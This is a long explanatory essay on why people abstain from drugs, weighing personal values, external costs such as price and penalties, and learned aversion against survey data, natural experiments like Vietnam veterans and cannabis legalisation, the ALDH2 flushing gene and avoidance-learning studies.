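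Suppose that the only later consequence of taking cocaine is that the hospital will certainly dismiss Maya. Cao and colleagues' model then gives

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(\text{refuse})}{\pi(\text{take})} = \left[f(\text{refuse}) - f(\text{take})\right] + \gamma\left[v(\text{employed}) - v(\text{dismissed})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is how often she makes each choice and $\lambda$ is how random her choices are. The first bracket is how much she prefers refusing cocaine to taking it, apart from any penalty. In the second bracket, $v$ is how good her future looks with or without her job, and $\gamma$ discounts that future.

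If Maya refuses 95% of offers and $\lambda$ is 1, the left side is about 2.9. She might prefer refusing by 2.9 units for its own sake and not care about her job. Or she might prefer taking cocaine by 2 units and refuse because she would lose 4.9 units if dismissed. An observer who sees only her choices at this hospital can't tell which is true.

Now suppose the hospital stops dismissing people for using cocaine, so the second bracket no longer matters. Maya still refuses 95% of offers if she prefers refusing for its own sake, but only about 12% if fear of dismissal was stopping her. Cao and colleagues connect this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that people change how they make decisions when policy changes. A description that fits Maya's present choices perfectly could be badly wrong about her choices after a reform.

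More generally, they prove that choices in two environments are enough to identify the rewards, except for a constant added to all of them, which would not affect any choice. The environments must differ enough in what actions lead to, or in how heavily the agent discounts the future. A small difference may not help in practice. If the hospital reduced the penalty by only a tenth, the Maya who feared dismissal would still refuse about 92% of offers, and a survey could easily fail to distinguish that from 95%.

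The proof also requires the researcher to know what each action leads to and how much the agent discounts the future. The researcher must also have watched long enough to learn how often the agent makes each choice, but most people get few offers of cocaine. The agent has to know the consequences too. If the supply became clean and Ben had not heard about it, he would go on refusing, and someone who assumed he was well informed would conclude that he disliked cocaine for its own sake.

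Finally, the agent's goals must be the same in both environments, which is the hardest condition to meet. People who grew up seeing a drug's costs differ from people who didn't in both their aversion to it and the penalties they face, so both factors vary when a researcher compares generations. The researcher could hold aversion steadier by following the same adults through a sudden reform. In the worked example, this would reveal the 12-point fall but not the further 30 points, which depend on what those adults' children grow up seeing.

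## What surveys and trends can show

Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan project, has surveyed American teenagers about drugs every year since 1975. It records which drugs students use, how risky they think each one is and whether they disapprove of using it. Students' fear of a drug and their disapproval of it have tended to rise and fall together, so when use falls, it is hard to tell whether fear of the costs or a change in values explains the decline.

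### Why cannabis use fell in the 1980s

The share of American high-school seniors who had used cannabis in the previous year fell from half in 1978 to 39% in 1986. In *Explaining the Recent Decline in Marijuana Use*, Bachman, Johnston and colleagues (1988) examined whether this happened because teenagers had become more conventional in general or because they had changed their minds about cannabis in particular.

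The data came from about 17,000 students a year in the graduating classes of 1976 to 1986. Each student filled in one of five versions of the questionnaire. In one version, students rated how much people risk harming themselves, "physically or in other ways", if they smoke cannabis regularly. In another, students said whether they disapproved of adults doing so. About 3,000 students a year answered each question.

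Bachman and colleagues also had data on each student's sex, grades, truancy, hours of paid work, income, religious commitment, political views and evenings out. Together these eight factors accounted for a quarter of the variation in cannabis use between students. But they could not explain the decline in use, because use fell among truants and non-truants alike, and most of the eight barely changed. Religious students used less cannabis, but the share of students with the strongest commitment fell from 23% in 1980 to 17% in 1986, which would predict more cannabis use, not less.

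Perceived risk changed far more. The table shows average use on a scale from 1 (not at all in the past year) to 7 (40 times or more). The bottom row is the average of the other rows, weighted by group size.

| Perceived risk of regular use | Share of seniors, 1978 | Share of seniors, 1986 | Average use, 1978 | Average use, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3% | 1.2% | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Slight | 23.4% | 5.3% | 4.4 | 4.9 |
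| Moderate | 27.7% | 19.1% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Great | 36.5% | 74.5% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| **All** | | | **3.0** | **2.2** |

Average use fell overall, although it rose in three of the four groups. To see what would have happened if students had not changed their minds about the risk, we can combine the 1986 averages with the 1978 shares:

$$0.123 \times 5.3 + 0.234 \times 4.9 + 0.277 \times 3.1 + 0.365 \times 1.7 \approx 3.3$$

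On these figures, use would have risen slightly instead of falling. Bachman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by regression. Adjusting for the eight background facts reduced the coefficient for the yearly trend only from 0.125 to 0.105, but adjusting for either perceived risk or disapproval removed the downward trend entirely.

This doesn't quite prove that attitudes caused the whole decline. The group who saw great risk doubled in size, so by 1986 it must have included many students who would have seen only moderate risk in 1978. Those students probably used more cannabis than the group's original members, which would raise the group's average use and could hide a fall caused by something else, such as price. The Michigan researchers concluded in their report on 1975–2017, excerpted on the website Drug Policy Facts, that price probably played an important role in this decline.

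### Whether fear or disapproval came first

Bachman and colleagues separated students' attitudes to cannabis from their general way of life, but did not separate fear from disapproval. While the share of seniors who saw great risk in regular use doubled, the share who strongly disapproved of it rose from about 40% to 67%. Either change can account for the whole decline in cannabis use, so we can't tell from the decline which one mattered.

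The researchers also could not put perceived danger and disapproval into one model, because the annual surveys asked about them on different versions of the questionnaire and no student answered both questions. Only a special sample of about 1,000 seniors answered both, in 1979. Their answers had a correlation of 0.53, which is strong for attitudes but low enough that many students could have seen danger without disapproving, or disapproved without seeing danger.

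Bachman and colleagues proposed a causal order. They believed that new information about cannabis had persuaded students that it was risky, and that this perceived risk reduced use both directly and by increasing disapproval. If so, disapproval mediated part of the effect of perceived risk, much as the third position would predict. But they did not test this order with a formal model, and they compared their method to that of a lawyer with mostly circumstantial evidence.

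The psychologist Richard Jessor had pointed out that students might have cut down on cannabis first and decided afterwards that it was harmful. *Changes in Marijuana Use Linked to Changes in Perceived Risks and Disapproval*, a 1986 paper, tested this by comparing students in different years who used cannabis equally often. Frequent users, occasional users and non-users had all become more likely to see cannabis as risky and to disapprove of it. Falling use therefore can't be the main reason attitudes changed, although some third factor could have changed both.

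Attitudes moved the other way in the 1990s, which gives a clue about timing. Between 1991 and 1997, the share of seniors who saw great risk in regular cannabis use fell by 21 percentage points, and use rose. The survey team's report for 2011, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Disapproval of Marijuana Use Among Youth in the US*, notes that perceived risk began to fall a year before use began to rise. The disapproval that students reported among their friends dropped sharply from 1993, after perceived risk had begun to fall. This fits the order that Bachman and colleagues proposed.

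The opposite order has some support too. In *Parent and Peer Influence on Recreational Use of Pain Medication*, which also covered cannabis, people whose parents and friends disapproved more of the drug thought it riskier, and people who thought it riskier used less. Both orders could be right. If Maya's school friends had disapproved of cannabis, she might have concluded that it was dangerous, then come to disapprove of it herself and told others so.

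Even a survey that perfectly separated perceived risk from disapproval would not separate external costs from values. A girl who fears that cannabis would make her neglect her little brother might report a great risk of harm "in other ways", although her reason is a value. A boy might disapprove of cannabis only because he thinks it damages the lungs, and stop disapproving if he learned otherwise.

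### When price and supply changed

Price and availability are easier to classify, since both are external costs. Cocaine use fell in the late 1980s even though the drug was becoming cheaper and easier to get, which is the opposite of what we would expect if price and availability explained most changes in drug use.

*National Survey Results on Drug Use, 1975–2025* (Miech, Patrick and colleagues, 2026) describes how closely high school seniors' use of cocaine followed their beliefs about it. Between 1975 and 1980, the share who saw great risk in trying cocaine once or twice fell from 43% to 31%, and use rose rapidly. Neither changed much over the next six years. Then, between 1986 and 1987, the share who saw great risk jumped from 34% to 48%, and use fell significantly for the first time. It kept falling until at least 1990. During much of this decline, cocaine's street price fell and students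 said the drug was getting easier to find.

When people want less of something, sellers often have to charge less for it, so use and price can fall together. The Michigan researchers called cocaine's falling price "contrary to the supply/demand model", but it contradicts only an explanation based on supply. The cocaine figures suggest that students wanted the drug less, but they don't show why. A student who avoids cocaine after learning that it can stop the heart is responding to an external cost, just like one who can't afford it.

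LSD is a better example of supply affecting drug use. Its use fell dramatically in the early to mid 2000s, and changes in perceived risk and disapproval could not explain the fall. But students had found LSD much harder to get, and the researchers think this very likely played a key role, so some students may have gone without LSD because they couldn't find any, not because they refused it.

Heroin use rose in the 1990s, when dealers began selling heroin pure enough to snort or smoke. The researchers think this very likely contributed to the increase, rather than any change in beliefs about injecting. Some of the new users may have been avoiding the needle rather than the drug, but their earlier refusals would have looked like an aversion to heroin until somebody offered it in another form.

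These cases concern changes in drug use, which are small compared with the number of people who abstain throughout. In 2025, 47% of seniors saw great risk in trying cocaine once or twice, and 1.4% had used it in the past year. Even if all of those users came from the 53% who did not see great risk, about 97% of that group had not used cocaine that year. Some of them saw a moderate risk, and others may have feared arrest, had no interest or never received an offer. Perceived danger could therefore explain why cocaine use rises and falls without explaining why it is always so uncommon.

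### Less fear of cannabis without more use

For cannabis, even the link between perceived danger and changes in use weakened after 2000. The share of seniors who saw great risk in regular use fell from 58% in 2000 to 22% in 2021, the lowest on record, then rose to 39% by 2025. Past-year use among students varied by only a few percentage points until 2020, then dropped during the pandemic, whereas the earlier pattern would have meant two decades of rising use.

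| | Seniors who saw great risk in regular cannabis use | Seniors who had used cannabis in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 37% | 50% |
| 2025 | 39% | 26% |

About the same share of seniors saw great risk in marijuana use in both years, but only half as many had used it in 2025. A separate government survey also found record low use, at 12.9% of high-school students, according to *Teen Marijuana Use Hits All-Time Low As More States Legalize It* (Angell, 2026).

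Miech and colleagues suggest that the decline in cigarette smoking may have hidden the effect of the fall in perceived risk. Teenagers who smoke cigarettes are much more likely to use cannabis, so cannabis use should have fallen as fewer took up smoking. On this account, lower perceived risk did increase cannabis use, but the decline in smoking offset the increase. We can't confirm this from the two trends alone, because much else in teenagers' lives changed over the same twenty years.

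For the period since 2020, Miech and colleagues suggest that the pandemic may have broken up groups of friends who encouraged drug use and stopped those groups from recruiting younger members. Students who returned to school would then have met fewer people who offered them drugs. That could reduce drug use for years without changing what students value or what penalties they face.

Abstinence has also become much more general. In 2025, 66% of high school seniors had gone at least 30 days without alcohol, cannabis, cigarettes or nicotine vapes, compared with 24% who reported abstaining in 1976. Bachman and colleagues looked for a general change in students' way of life in the 1980s and found too little to explain the decline in cannabis use then. The recent decline looks more like such a change, but it does not extend to adults. NIH's *Elevated use of cannabis, nicotine among U.S. adults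 continues into 2025* (2026) describes adult cannabis use as at or near record levels, so Americans as a whole have not turned against the drug.

Questions about risk can also be unreliable. *Abrupt peaks in perceived risk of occasional drug use* describes a repeated survey of students in which the share who saw high risk in occasional drug use jumped in 2006, right after the order of the questions changed. The share rose among both users and non-users of nearly every drug. Monitoring the Future moved from paper to tablets in 2019, and students answering on tablets were about six percentage points more likely to report great risk on one question about vaping nicotine. An effect of that size could distort a comparison between neighbouring years but would be much too small to produce the 36-point fall for cannabis.

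### The reasons people give

Researchers can also ask people for their reasons instead of inferring them from trends. Peters, Kok and Schaalma (2008), in *Careers in ecstasy use*, interviewed 32 people recruited at Dutch dance events, where roughly two-thirds of visitors use ecstasy. Five had described themselves as non-users. The non-users mentioned fear of the drug's immediate effects, damage to their health and addiction, and some said they could enjoy themselves without it. But a number of them seemed to be following a strict moral principle rather than weighing consequences at all.

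The values explanation predicts this kind of answer, but only a handful of people gave it. Peters and colleagues also linked the principle to a belief that all drugs are destructive and addictive, so it may have begun as a learned aversion. The interviews don't show whether these people would keep to their principle if they came to believe that ecstasy was harmless.

The former ecstasy users whom Peters and colleagues interviewed gave different reasons. Most had drifted away from the drug because they had new responsibilities or had lost interest, though some had suffered serious effects. The interviewees rarely described deciding never to take it again. The researchers concluded that health worries played little part in quitting.

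In an earlier German study, 75% of the people who had stopped using drugs cited fear of reduced efficiency, 62% fear of damage to their health and 37% addiction, while 44% said they had stopped for no special reason. If these figures all describe the same group, at least 19% of its members must have cited both reduced efficiency and no special reason. In an internet survey, the most common reason was "moving on", at 16%, followed by negative effects, at 14%. The results may differ because the studies included different people, or because researchers asked the question differently.

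Swedish students' answers are closer to the idea of learned aversion. For *How to prevent alcohol and illicit drug use among students* (2021), Kvillemo, Hiltunen and colleagues interviewed 20 students aged 15 to 19, mostly from a wealthy part of the Stockholm region. Only three avoided both alcohol and illicit drugs. Some students were wary of illicit drugs because they had seen friends become "weird" or lazy after using them. Others did not want to disappoint their parents or put their studies at risk, and a few objected to supporting illegal drug production.

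The same students also listed excuses that people at a party would accept, such as schoolwork, a sports event the next day or having come by moped. A student who has told her friends all year that she doesn't drink because of football may give an interviewer the same answer. Kvillemo, Hiltunen and their co-authors acknowledged that interviewees may give socially acceptable answers.

Occasionally a stated reason is easy to classify. A 19-year-old woman quoted in *Identity Formation, Marijuana and "The Self"* had stayed off drugs at school because her grandmother had promised her $5,000 towards university if she did. She said she had been tempted and might still try cannabis. Another woman of the same age had made a pact with her boyfriend that neither would use it. She didn't know whether he had kept his promise, but she liked the idea that the pact made them different from other couples.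 Her reason is much harder to classify, because she may have valued abstaining, the relationship or her reputation.

The reasons people give most often may also fail to distinguish abstainers from users. *Attitudes of Patients with Non-Psychotic Mental Disorders Towards Cannabis After Its Legalization* compared patients who had used cannabis in the past year with those who had not. Both groups most often named harm to mental health as a reason not to use it. They differed most in how strongly they rejected drugs in general and wanted to keep away from cannabis users, by at least 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Their fear of a police investigation differed by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that general rejection of drugs matters more than people's stated reasons imply, although people may also reject drugs less once they have started using them.

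If an interviewer asked Maya why she refused the cocaine, she might say that she wanted to be awake for her daughter. She could be sincere and still be wrong about what she would do without the other deterrents. She has never received an offer that threatened only her morning with her daughter, or only her job, so she can't know from experience whether either reason alone would be enough to make her refuse. The interviewer could ask what she would do if cocaine were harmless and nobody could find out, but she would be predicting her behavior in a situation she has never faced. Her answer also wouldn't explain how she came to care about refusing.

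### Moral objection and fear among smokers

Following people over time avoids some of these problems, because researchers can compare what people believe now with what they do later. *Does Moralization Motivate Smokers to Quit?* (Helweg-Larsen, 2014) tested whether smokers who morally objected to smoking were more likely to cut down or plan to quit. The study surveyed nationally representative samples of 429 smokers in Denmark, which was fairly tolerant of smoking, and 431 in the United States, which was stricter. Participants answered a second survey six months later.

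Danish smokers had weaker moral objections to smoking than Americans did and thought they were less likely to get lung cancer. But the Danes who objected more strongly in the first survey were smoking less by the second and rated their own risk higher than before. They also became somewhat more inclined to quit, though this result was only marginally significant. Moral objection appeared to affect plans to quit by raising perceived risk.

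Among Americans, moral objection did not predict less smoking or stronger plans to quit, and it only marginally predicted higher perceived risk. One possible reason is that, in a country that condemned smoking more, people who would quit on moral grounds had already done so, and those who still smoked were rarely moved by moral objections.

The Danish result reverses the order that Bachman and colleagues proposed for cannabis, in which students first came to see the drug as dangerous and then disapproved of it. In the Danish case, people who already objected to smoking came to see it as more dangerous. A smoker who feels ashamed of smoking may pay more attention to news about lung cancer or find it easier to believe. If that happens with illegal drugs too, we can't treat a person's fear of a drug as a simple measure of its external costs, because their values may have increased it.

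However, two surveys can't fully establish the order of three things. Perceived risk and plans to quit both changed between the two surveys, so people may have decided to quit and then come to see smoking as more dangerous. All the participants already smoked, so the results also may not apply to people who have never tried the drug they avoid.

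## What happens when the costs change

Surveys of smokers and teenagers mostly record what people believe while the costs of a drug stay roughly the same. A more direct test is to change a cost and see who starts using the drug. The table shows what each explanation predicts when a large cost disappears.

| Explanation | Adults who already avoid the drug | People who grow up afterwards |
|---|---|---|
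| Values | Little change | Little change |
| External costs | Use rises quickly | Use stays at the higher level |
| Learned aversion | Little change at first | Use rises, because fewer people acquire the aversion |

Only the cost explanation predicts a quick rise in drug use. The other two explanations make the same prediction for adults, so we can't tell them apart without waiting for the next generation. In the earlier worked example, for instance, avoidance fell by 12 points at first and by 42 in the end.

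These predictions assume that people know the cost has gone and that nothing else has changed. Real events rarely meet both conditions.

### American soldiers in Vietnam

In 1971, President Nixon feared that thousands of soldiers would come home from Vietnam addicted to heroin. His drug adviser, Jerome Jaffe, asked the sociologist Lee Robins to find out what happened to them. *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) describes how her team took a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned that September, and another 450 who had tested positive for opiates. The team interviewed 95% of the men 8 to 12 months after their return and collected urine samples from 92%.

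In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used it heavily enough to suffer withdrawal symptoms. After coming home, 10% used it and just under 1% became addicted again. At a three-year follow-up, 5% had been addicted at some point since their return.

The men were the same in both places, so differences in upbringing can't explain why their heroin use rose and fell. A third of them used heroin, whatever values they had learned at home, while only 2.4% of American adults today have ever tried it.

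Soldiers faced different costs in Vietnam than at home. Heroin in Vietnam was about 90% pure and cost $6 a day, while an American street bag was about 10% pure and cost $20. Pure heroin is easy to smoke, so a soldier could try it without a needle. Two-thirds of the users in Vietnam smoked it and 9% injected it. In the United States, where heroin was weak and expensive, injecting was the most efficient way to use it.

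But other things changed along with the price. Robins wrote that the men first met heroin without "high prices, impure drugs, or the presence of a disapproving family", a list that mixes two external costs with a social norm. *Drugs, Vietnam, and the Vietnam veteran*, an overview from the 1970s, also names relaxed taboos against drugs in the United States and the soldiers' need to escape the stress of combat. According to *The impact of Vietnam service on heroin-addicted veterans* (1979), addicted veterans who said serving in Vietnam had affected their drug use usually mentioned relief from fear and tension. So heroin did more for soldiers than for civilians, and soldiers might have used more of it even at American prices.

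When Robins asked the veterans why they weren't using heroin at home, they mainly said that they feared addiction, damage to their health and arrest, and that friends and family strongly disapproved. Most said heroin was easy to get where they lived.

The veterans' use of other drugs suggests that they hadn't turned against intoxication. They went on using cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at about the same rates as in Vietnam. Heavy drinking had fallen in Vietnam, where the army allowed enlisted men no alcohol except beer, and it rose again afterwards, including among men who had used heroin there. Hall and Weier think some heavy drinkers had switched to heroin in Vietnam and then switched back. Changes in costs and availability explain this pattern more easily than changes in what the men cared about.

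A defender of the values explanation can reply that using heroin in Vietnam threatened less of what soldiers valued. A soldier on leave there couldn't neglect a family on the other side of the world, as he could at home. The 57% who used no opiates in Vietnam also need explaining, because price and purity can't have deterred many of them. They may have held values that opposed opiate use, learned an aversion to it at home, or had no interest.

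Australia had a similar change in supply in the early 1990s, without a war. Cheap, pure heroin that people could smoke became widely available, and its use spread from disadvantaged youth into the middle classes. The epidemic ended after supply fell abruptly at the end of 2000. Middle-class Australians presumably loved their families as much during the epidemic as before and after it. At least some of them must have avoided heroin before supply changed because it was expensive, scarce or hard to use without a needle.

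### Legalising cannabis

A change in the law can remove one cost while people stay in the same town with the same friends. In April 2024, Germany made it legal for adults to possess cannabis for personal use and to grow it at home or in a club. *Attitudes of Patients with Non-Psychotic Mental Disorders Towards Cannabis After Its Legalization* compares 143 patients who answered a questionnaire at a psychiatric hospital in Essen in 2022 with 117 who answered it there in 2024–25. The study left out people with psychosis or a substance use disorder.

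| | 2022 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Named illegality as the main reason not to use cannabis | 11.2% | 1.7% |
| Fear of a police investigation (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Belief that people should live without drugs (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Would not buy cannabis from a licensed shop | 58.7% | 71.8% |
| Had used cannabis in the previous 12 months | 29.4% | 23.1% |

Fear of the police fell, as we would expect, but patients' general rejection of drugs and their worries about mental illness and addiction didn't change significantly. Only 2.6% of the second group said they would join a cannabis club and 0.9% said they would grow their own, although another 7% to 9% said "perhaps" to each.

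This is weak evidence against the cost explanation, because the law removed a cost that was already small. Police in that part of Germany still filed complaints about small amounts, but the authorities had not pursued them for more than twenty years. Most patients also had other reasons to abstain that the reform did not change, such as fear for their mental health.

We can't learn much from the figures for use either. A patient who took part in October 2024 was reporting on a year that began in October 2023, six months before the law changed. The samples are also small, so even if the two groups were otherwise alike, the true change could be anything from a fall of 17 percentage points to a rise of 4.

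The two groups of patients may not have been alike. The researchers surveyed different people each time, and far more patients refused in the second period, partly because another study was running on the same wards. The question about shops had also changed in meaning. In 2022, a licensed shop sounded like the only future source of legal cannabis, but by 2025 patients could get it legally in other ways. The public debate about legalisation had also drawn attention to cannabis's harms, which may have put some people off just as the legal penalty disappeared.

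A much larger American study, *Impacts of recreational cannabis legalization on cannabis use* (2023) by Stephanie Zellers and colleagues, comes closer to holding people's upbringing constant. It used data on about 3,400 adult twins, including 111 identical pairs in which one twin lived in a state where recreational cannabis was legal and the other did not. The twins in the legal states used cannabis about 20% more often, after the researchers accounted for how often each had used it before 2014.

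Identical twins have the same genes and usually the same childhood, so they probably saw the same costs when they were young. The difference between them is therefore more likely to come from present circumstances, as the cost explanation predicts. But states where cannabis is legal differ from other states in price, convenience and stigma as well as in the risk of arrest, and some twins may have moved there because they liked cannabis. The 20% also refers to how often people use cannabis, so it could come from users going from five days a month to six while abstainers continue to abstain.

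People's views of how risky a drug is and how acceptable it is can also change separately after legalisation. The German researchers cite a general population study from Canada, where people became more accepting of recreational cannabis use but also more likely to see it as addictive and bad for mental health. Acceptance rose more among people who had not used cannabis before legalisation. If abstainers grow more tolerant of other people's use, their children may grow up less averse to it, but it will take another decade or more to find out.

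### A cost set by genes

Laws and prices change for reasons that may also affect what people value, but people's genes don't depend on their values. The body turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, a toxic chemical that an enzyme called ALDH2 then breaks down. *The Alcohol Flushing Response* (Brooks, Enoch and colleagues, 2009) explains that many East Asians inherit a variant of the ALDH2 gene that produces an inactive enzyme. When they drink, acetaldehyde builds up and causes a flushed face, nausea and a racing heart. People with two copies of the variant can hardly drink at all, while those with one copy have a milder reaction, which some get used to.

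This bodily cost has a large effect. In *Association of Genetically Determined Aldehyde Dehydrogenase 2 Activity with Diabetic Complications*, a study of 4,400 Japanese people with type 2 diabetes, 28.8% of those without the variant had never been drinkers, compared with 60.0% of those with one copy and 93.9% of those with two. That pattern is hard to explain by values, because parents pass on the variant at random, whatever they believe about alcohol.

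People with and without the variant may still differ in upbringing, though. A child with the variant must have inherited it from a parent, who probably drank less because of it and may have set an example. Studying adopted children avoids this problem because they don't get their genes from the people who raise them. *Biology, Genetics, and Environment*, a review of research on alcohol metabolism, describes adoptees of Asian descent in whom the variant gave more protection against drinking when their adoptive parents drank lightly than when their adoptive parents drank heavily. So the same bodily cost deters people more in some families than in others.

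It also deters people more in some decades than in others. Susumu Higuchi and colleagues tested stored DNA from Japanese alcoholics and found that 3% of patients from 1979 had one copy of the variant, compared with 8% in 1986 and 13% in 1992. The variant can't have spread through the population that fast. Brooks and colleagues attribute the rise to social pressure, because drinking with coworkers after work had become an essential part of Japanese business life as the country's alcohol consumption grew.

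We can estimate how much protection the variant lost. In the diabetes study, 37.6% of people had one copy and 54.6% had none. If the same was true of Japan as a whole, and no alcoholics had two copies, the odds of being an alcoholic patient for someone with one copy, relative to someone with none, were about

$$\frac{0.03/0.97}{0.376/0.546} \approx 0.045 \quad \text{in 1979}, \qquad \frac{0.13/0.87}{0.376/0.546} \approx 0.22 \quad \text{in 1992}$$

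On these assumptions, the odds of alcoholism for people with the variant rose from about 1/22 of other people's odds to between 1/5 and 1/4. The nausea was just as unpleasant, but it prevented much less alcoholism.

The cost explanation could still account for this change in behaviour, even though the cost of drinking stayed the same, because refusing a drink can also carry a cost. A salesman who went home early in 1992 might have offended his manager, and if that worried him more than the nausea did, he was still responding to a cost. Or he may have come to value his colleagues' company. Higuchi's figures don't separate these motives, and other things changed over the same thirteen years, possibly including which drinkers sought treatment.

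Social custom can reduce drinking about as much as the gene variant that causes flushing. In *ALDH2 p.E504K Variation and Sex Are Major Factors*, a study of the oldest Japanese, 82.8% of men without the variant drank, compared with 36.4% of men with one copy. Only 33.7% of women without the variant drank, although they could do so without flushing. These women grew up when drinking was much less respectable for women, but the figures don't show whether those who abstained feared gossip, disliked alcohol or thought drinking was wrong.

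Brooks and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that some young people reduce this cost by taking antihistamines to hide the flushing, and carry on drinking. This probably increases their risk of cancer of the oesophagus. For them, at least, the flushing has remained an external cost and has not become a reason they accept for not drinking.

### Imagining the costs away

Researchers can't make heroin perfectly safe to see who would take it, but philosophers can ask people to imagine a similar choice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described an experience machine that could give people any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They wouldn't know that none of it was real. Others could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after them. Nozick thought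 people would refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

When researchers asked people this question, most said they would refuse, but their answers depended heavily on what they would be giving up and where they imagined starting.

| Experiment | What participants imagined | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
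| Weijers (2014) | Choosing for a stranger who has spent half his life in the machine | 55% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already being in the machine, with no details of their real life | 46% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already being in it, when they are really a millionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already being in it, when they are really in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | An offer to enter the machine | 29% |
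| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | An offer of a pill that gives pleasant experiences | 53% |

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard asked people whether they would leave Nozick's experience machine if they learned they were already in it. If people refuse to enter the machine because they value reality, most should want to leave. Only about half did when they were told nothing about their real life or told that it was good. De Brigard argued that many people prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. That would lead them to refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it.

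Status quo bias can't be the whole explanation, though. If people cared only about pleasant experiences and keeping what they had, nearly everyone in the machine should have stayed. About half were willing to give up a pleasant life for a real one they knew nothing about, which suggests that reality matters to them, though not enough for many people to choose a real life in prison.

Dan Weijers tried to remove status quo bias altogether in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*. His participants chose between the machine and reality for a stranger who had been switching between them without knowing it, so neither was his normal life. The machine had given him most of his best experiences, and a small majority chose it for him. But people may be more willing to choose pleasure for a stranger than for themselves, so this doesn't show exactly how much of the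 original refusal was due to status quo bias.

In *Nozick's Experience Machine*, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven asked people about a pill as well as the machine. The pill is closer to an ordinary drug, and someone who takes it can still go to work and collect their daughter from school. While 29% would accept the machine, 53% would take the pill, and an even larger share would take a pill that improved their general functioning. So people seem to object less to artificial pleasure than to losing the rest of their lives. That fits the explanation from values, in which Maya refuses cocaine because of what it might replace. It also suggests that many people would accept a drug that replaced nothing.

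De Brigard's method would work for drugs, though none of these experiments was about cocaine or heroin. Suppose Maya learns that her morning coffee has always contained a harmless stimulant that makes her feel wonderful. If she would keep drinking the coffee but would refuse the same stimulant from a stranger at a party, habit or suspicion partly explains her refusal.

The participants also had to believe the scenario. In Weijers's study, some of the people who refused Nozick's offer worried that the machine might break down, although the scenario had ruled that out. People may similarly keep guarding against a real drug's old dangers after a government makes it safer.

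### Why avoidance can outlast the danger

In *Traumatic Avoidance Learning* (1953), Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne described an experiment on dogs that showed how long this can last. They put each dog in a box with two compartments separated by a low barrier. A signal came on, and ten seconds later the dog received a severe electric shock unless it had jumped to the other side. The dogs quickly learned to jump as soon as the signal came on. The experimenters then switched off the shock, and the dogs were still jumping 200 trials later.

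A dog that jumps in time never gets shocked, whether or not the shock is still connected. Its experience after a jump is therefore no evidence that the danger has gone:

$$\frac{P(\text{no shock} \mid \text{jump, danger gone})}{P(\text{no shock} \mid \text{jump, danger remains})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

The dog would have to stay where it was to learn that the shocks had stopped. Solomon and his colleagues blocked some dogs' way with a sheet of glass, so that the signal came and no shock followed. Many of these dogs still jumped when they could. The experimenters also tried shocking dogs for jumping, but that often failed to stop them too. Combining the two methods worked much better than using either alone.

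People can make the same mistake without any trauma. After a bad experience with something, they tend to stop trying it, so they learn nothing more about it and a mistaken bad impression can last indefinitely. Jerker Denrell and James March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. A mistaken good impression doesn't last as long, because people keep trying the thing and find out they were wrong.

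Suppose 1,000 people try a restaurant that serves a good meal 70% of the time, and each person stops going after one bad meal. After five visits, about 168 will still be customers. If the restaurant then hires a better chef and never serves another bad meal, the other 832 won't discover it for themselves. Their absence years later doesn't show that they object to the restaurant on principle.

Someone who has never taken cocaine is in a similar position, except that her bad impression came from other people. Unlike a dog, she could correct it by watching others or by reading. But people who dislike a drug often avoid those who use it. In the German study, abstainers were less likely than recent users to have noticed someone become sluggish from cannabis, so many abstainers may see little of its harms or its harmless use.

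Adults who keep abstaining after a cost disappears may therefore be like Ben, who still feared fentanyl because he hadn't heard that the supply was clean. To learn whether a value or a lasting aversion is keeping people away, researchers have to study those who know about the change. Even direct experience of safety may not end an aversion quickly, as the dogs behind the glass suggest.

A sudden increase in use is easier to interpret, because people who start soon after a cost falls can't have had an aversion strong enough to stop them. Even then, they may have started because the drug became more appealing, as it did for soldiers at war, or because their friends' opinion of it changed.

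### The most informative feasible study

A good study would need to track adults and teenagers through the same reform, and make sure that some of the adults knew about it. Cannabis is the obvious drug to study. Germany considered licensed cannabis shops but left them for a possible second stage of its reform. A country could open such shops in some districts five years before the rest, choosing the early districts by lottery. The lottery would make it unlikely that the early districts were already more tolerant of cannabis.

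Before any shop opened, researchers would recruit adults who had never used cannabis, along with children aged 13, who would be 18 by the time the late districts opened their shops. They would ask each person separately about fear of arrest, fear for their health, expected stigma, disgust, moral objection and lack of interest, so that they would later know which attitude had come first. They would then give a random half of the adults a clear account of what the law now allowed, what the products contained and which health risks remained.

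To reliably detect a rise in use from 5% to 8%, the study would need about 1,100 people in each group, plus more to account for the fact that people in the same district tend to resemble each other. The Essen study had 260 people in total.

| Result in the early districts | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Use soon rises among adults, whether or not they received the account | The law, price or difficulty of getting cannabis had been holding them back |
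| Use rises only among adults who received the account | Others were still avoiding a penalty that had ended |
| Adults barely change, but teenagers use more and feel less disgust or moral objection than those in late districts | Adults had a learned aversion that fewer teenagers acquired |
| Adults barely change, and teenagers use more but have the same attitudes as those in late districts | Teenagers respond more to price and access |
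| Neither adults nor teenagers change | Values, lack of interest or the remaining costs keep people away |

Researchers would need to measure the teenagers' attitudes as well as their drug use, because a rise in use only among teenagers might just mean that young people respond more to a permanent fall in costs, as Stigler and Becker expect.

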